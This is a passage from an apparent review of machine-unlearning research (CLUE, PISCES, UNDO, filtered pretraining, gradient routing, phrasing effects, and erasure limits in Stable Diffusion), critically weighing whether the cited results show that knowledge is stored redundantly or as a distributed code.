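| AND: C needs both inputs | Yes | No |
| OR: C needs either input | No | Yes |
| Sum: each input adds to C | Yes | Yes |

CLUE then writes the circuits as a logical formula, in which each component is 1 if it should stay as it is and 0 if unlearning should change it. An OR gate shuts off only if both inputs are 0, while an AND gate shuts off if either input is 0. A solver looks for values that shut off the forget set's circuit and preserve the retain set's circuit.

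Sometimes no such values exist. Suppose the forget circuit needs A or B, and the retain circuit needs B and C. CLUE must change A and can leave C alone, but it would have to both change and preserve B. CLUE calls B a conflict neuron. It first trains the components that only the forget circuit needs, using the forget loss alone, then trains the conflict neurons on both losses.

In one experiment, the forget set covered hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and the retain set covered sentiment classification. CLUE lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 55.5% to 26.7%, while WAGLE, another method that selects which weights to edit, lowered it to 29.2%. Sentiment accuracy was 91.0% with CLUE and 77.1% with WAGLE. But CLUE also lowered average accuracy on other tasks from 62.4% to 38.8%, close to WAGLE's 38.4%. Although CLUE searches for the responsible components, it modified 58% of the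 model's parameters.

Chen and colleagues report no relearning test, so we don't know whether closing the alternative paths keeps the knowledge from returning. The two paths into an OR gate may also read the same stored copy, as the name movers and their backups did. When CLUE simplifies the forget circuit, it treats sums as OR gates and changes every contributor. It therefore handles a spread-out code the same way as duplicate copies, and we couldn't tell from its success which one the model had.

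PISCES, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits smaller units: the interpretable features that make up vectors in the MLP weights. A helper model splits the vectors into these features, an automated procedure picks the ones related to the target concept, and PISCES removes them from the weights. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, PISCES lowered accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7% and improved robustness by up to 38% over earlier methods. These results fit the idea that earlier edits missed some of the stored knowledge, but removing more of a single distributed code would have the same effect. PISCES also edits only the MLPs, so a copy in the token embeddings could survive.

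### Training a new network to imitate the old one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) uses distillation to show that a network's outputs reveal little about what its weights store.

1. They trained a reference network on all the material and a second network, the oracle, only on the material to be retained.
2. They trained two further networks, called students, to imitate the oracle. One started from the reference network's weights, the other from random weights.
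3. They fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forgotten material.

Before the fine-tuning, both students produced nearly the same outputs as the oracle. But the student that started from the reference weights relearned the material quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. An unlearning method can therefore match the outputs of an ideal model and still leave the knowledge easy to recover.

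Lee and colleagues turned this into a method called UNDO. It first applies ordinary unlearning, then mixes the weights with random noise, and finally trains the damaged network to imitate the unlearned one. More noise makes the result more resistant to relearning but requires more training to repair. On small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO matched the resistance of a network retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. That is still much more compute than ordinary unlearning uses, which may take only a few hundred steps.

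Starting distillation from random weights eliminates the knowledge whether it was stored in many copies, stored in a single spread-out code, or only suppressed. All three explanations therefore predict that distillation will work. They also predict success for distillation in the two-layer networks of Kodama and colleagues, and for methods such as Weight Distortion that move the weights far from their original values.

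UNDO could provide a better test of whether duplicate copies protect knowledge, because researchers can vary the amount of noise. They could teach a network some facts in one set of weights and others in two separate sets, making sure the network knows both groups equally well. If duplicates do protect knowledge, the facts with two copies should survive more noise.

### Controlling what gets stored

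Developers can avoid the problem by removing the unwanted text before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

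The models trained on filtered data had little knowledge to recover, so their resistance isn't evidence about how networks store knowledge. It does give other methods a standard to aim for. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a problem afterward has to train the model again.

Gradient routing keeps text about the unwanted knowledge in the training data but confines what the network learns from it to chosen weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe a newer version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. In their example, the unwanted knowledge is biology and the training data is English Wikipedia.

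1. In each layer, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.
2. On biology articles, update only the reserved weights.
3. On a random 10% of the other articles, switch the reserved weights off, so that the network learns to work without them.
4. On the remaining 90%, train all the weights as usual.

In the original use of SGTM, developers then delete the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reported that restoring the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps after SGTM as after RMU.

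SGTM comes close to a direct test of duplicate copies, because training on articles labeled as biology doesn't change any weights outside the set reserved for it. Unlabeled articles may still leave copies elsewhere, as when an article about a famous doctor explains a disease. But confining biology to a few weights also prevents a single code from spreading through the whole network. Researchers could test whether duplicate copies or a single spread-out code explains the results by training two reserved sets of weights on the same facts and comparing relearning after deleting one or both.

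### Teaching a fact in several phrasings

A model that learns a fact from several differently worded sentences might store several copies of it, which should make the fact harder to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether varied wording has this effect. They fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people, such as who someone's father is, using either one phrasing or three for each fact. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or the task vector method.

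Wu and colleagues increased the strength of unlearning step by step and plotted how much of the knowledge the model should keep remained at each level of forgetting. Their score is the area under this curve, adjusted for how well the model knew the facts at the start. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and higher scores are better. The table gives their results for gradient ascent with several phrasings of each fact in the unlearning data.

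| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 7B, family facts | Gemma 2 2B, family facts | Llama 2 7B, fictitious authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing for every fact | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Three phrasings for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| One phrasing for facts to forget, three for the rest | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Three phrasings for every fact | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

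Adding phrasings of the facts to be forgotten made unlearning harder, as expected from a simple redundancy account. But unlearning was slightly easier when every fact had three phrasings than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on varied wording leaves a model's knowledge better organized, which makes the facts to be forgotten easier to target.

The second result doesn't rule out redundancy, because the retained facts also had three phrasings. If phrasings create copies, the retained facts had more copies too and were better protected from damage. The first result doesn't establish redundancy either, because the model may have learned the facts with three phrasings more strongly in the same place. The number of passes over the training data stayed the same, so those facts appeared three times as often.

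A control that repeats the same sentence three times would separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition. The scores measure the trade-off during unlearning, not whether a forgotten fact returns afterward. A relearning test could show whether facts with several phrasings return more easily after the same amount of forgetting.

### The price when knowledge is shared

As with nonlinear erasure of activations, removing every copy of a fact does more damage when the fact is entangled with knowledge the model should keep. The way training data combines facts can create this entanglement. Wu and colleagues also taught Llama 2 the family facts in paragraphs that mixed everything about a person, then unlearned individual facts with gradient ascent. The score was 0.49, so the model lost facts it should have kept about as fast as the target facts. When each fact in the paragraph had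 its own sentence, the score rose to 0.60. Unlearning everything about certain people gave 0.55. Wu and colleagues suspect that after training on mixed paragraphs, the model ties all the facts about a person to that person's name, which would make it hard to remove one fact without the others.

Wybitul and colleagues varied entanglement in the model while keeping the training data fixed. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on Wikipedia and used SGTM for 0 to 100% of the training steps. Unlike developers who use SGTM for removal, they kept the reserved weights. With more SGTM, the final-layer representations of biology articles became more distinct from those of other articles.

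They then made each model unlearn biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about which weights SGTM had reserved. They compared the models by how much the loss on retained text had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent that focuses on words the model predicts confidently, the rise on retained text was roughly four times smaller in the least entangled models than in the model trained without SGTM. With a method that rewards distance from the original weights, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the standard errors overlapped.

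This is better evidence than a comparison of different datasets, but besides changing entanglement, SGTM concentrates biology in a small set of weights, which may also make it easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. They also found greater damage to knowledge of subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, which the unlearning methods were not set up to preserve.

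### A claimed limit for image generators

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some damage is unavoidable when concepts overlap. They tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as the target concepts. For each target, they measured how often the model avoided drawing it when a prompt named it, and how well the model could still draw similar things, such as a donkey after horses were erased. The original model scored 100 on the second measure.

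| Method | Prompts naming the target that no longer produce it | Similar concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% |

On average, no method exceeded 90% on the first measure and 80% on the second. Prompts that imply the target without naming it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse, also produced it more often after UCE or SEOT than after STEREO. The rate was 24.5% after SEOT and 3.5% after STEREO.

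To measure overlap, Wang and colleagues record the activations at one layer and one step of image generation. A concept's region consists of the activations from prompts that make the model draw that concept. The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target concept's region, by volume, that overlaps with other concepts' regions after all the regions are slightly enlarged. They estimate κ at 0.27 for castle and 0.89 for dog. STEREO preserved 32.0% of similar concepts after erasing castle but only 1.8% after erasing dog.

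Their theorem concerns an edited model that draws the target with probability at most ε for every possible prompt. It states that the average distance γ by which the edit moves the activations on prompts for other concepts must satisfy

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

L limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) therefore requires changing other concepts' activations.

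1. Suppose a prompt always produced a horse before the edit and now does so with probability at most ε. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Assume that the edit moves every activation in the horse region by at least this distance, including activations from prompts for other concepts.
3. A fraction κ of the horse region overlaps with other concepts, so at least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts must move too.

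The third step doesn't follow from the definition of κ alone. Suppose the model knows 1,000 other concepts, all equally common in the prompts, and only donkey overlaps with horse. Even if donkey covers 80% of the horse region, at most one in 1,000 non-horse prompts falls in the overlap, so the average movement could be tiny. The full proof adds a regularity assumption, which has to rule out cases like this for the bound to hold.

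The bound also gets weaker when a model can tell two nearby concepts apart. Suppose a horse prompt and a donkey prompt have activations a distance d apart, and the first always produces a horse while the second never does. The probability of a horse changes from 1 to 0 over the distance d, so L must be at least 1/d. The minimum average movement guaranteed by the theorem is then at most κ(1 − ε)d, which is small if the two prompts are close. If their activations are identical at the measured layer, no finite L works. Wang and colleagues recognize that other parts of the network also affect the image, and they treat L as a constant for the whole network, but this doesn't remove the difficulty.

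The evidence for a trade-off is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. When STEREO erased castle, the activations for similar concepts moved by an average of 75.9. When it erased the four animals, they moved by 233 to 257, as expected if damage grows with overlap. But most of that difference is between one building and four animals. When Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, all four methods they tested still preserved less as overlap increased, with rank correlations from −0.2 to −0.7. With only five targets, none of these correlations is statistically significant on its own.

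The estimates of overlap also depend on the step at which researchers measure it. The κ for castle was 0.27 at step 25 of 50 but 0.77 at step 10, although the ranking of the concepts stayed similar. The theorem gives a minimum for how far the activations move, not for how much the images degrade. An edit could move a donkey's activations a long way and still produce a good image of a donkey if later layers adjusted to the change.
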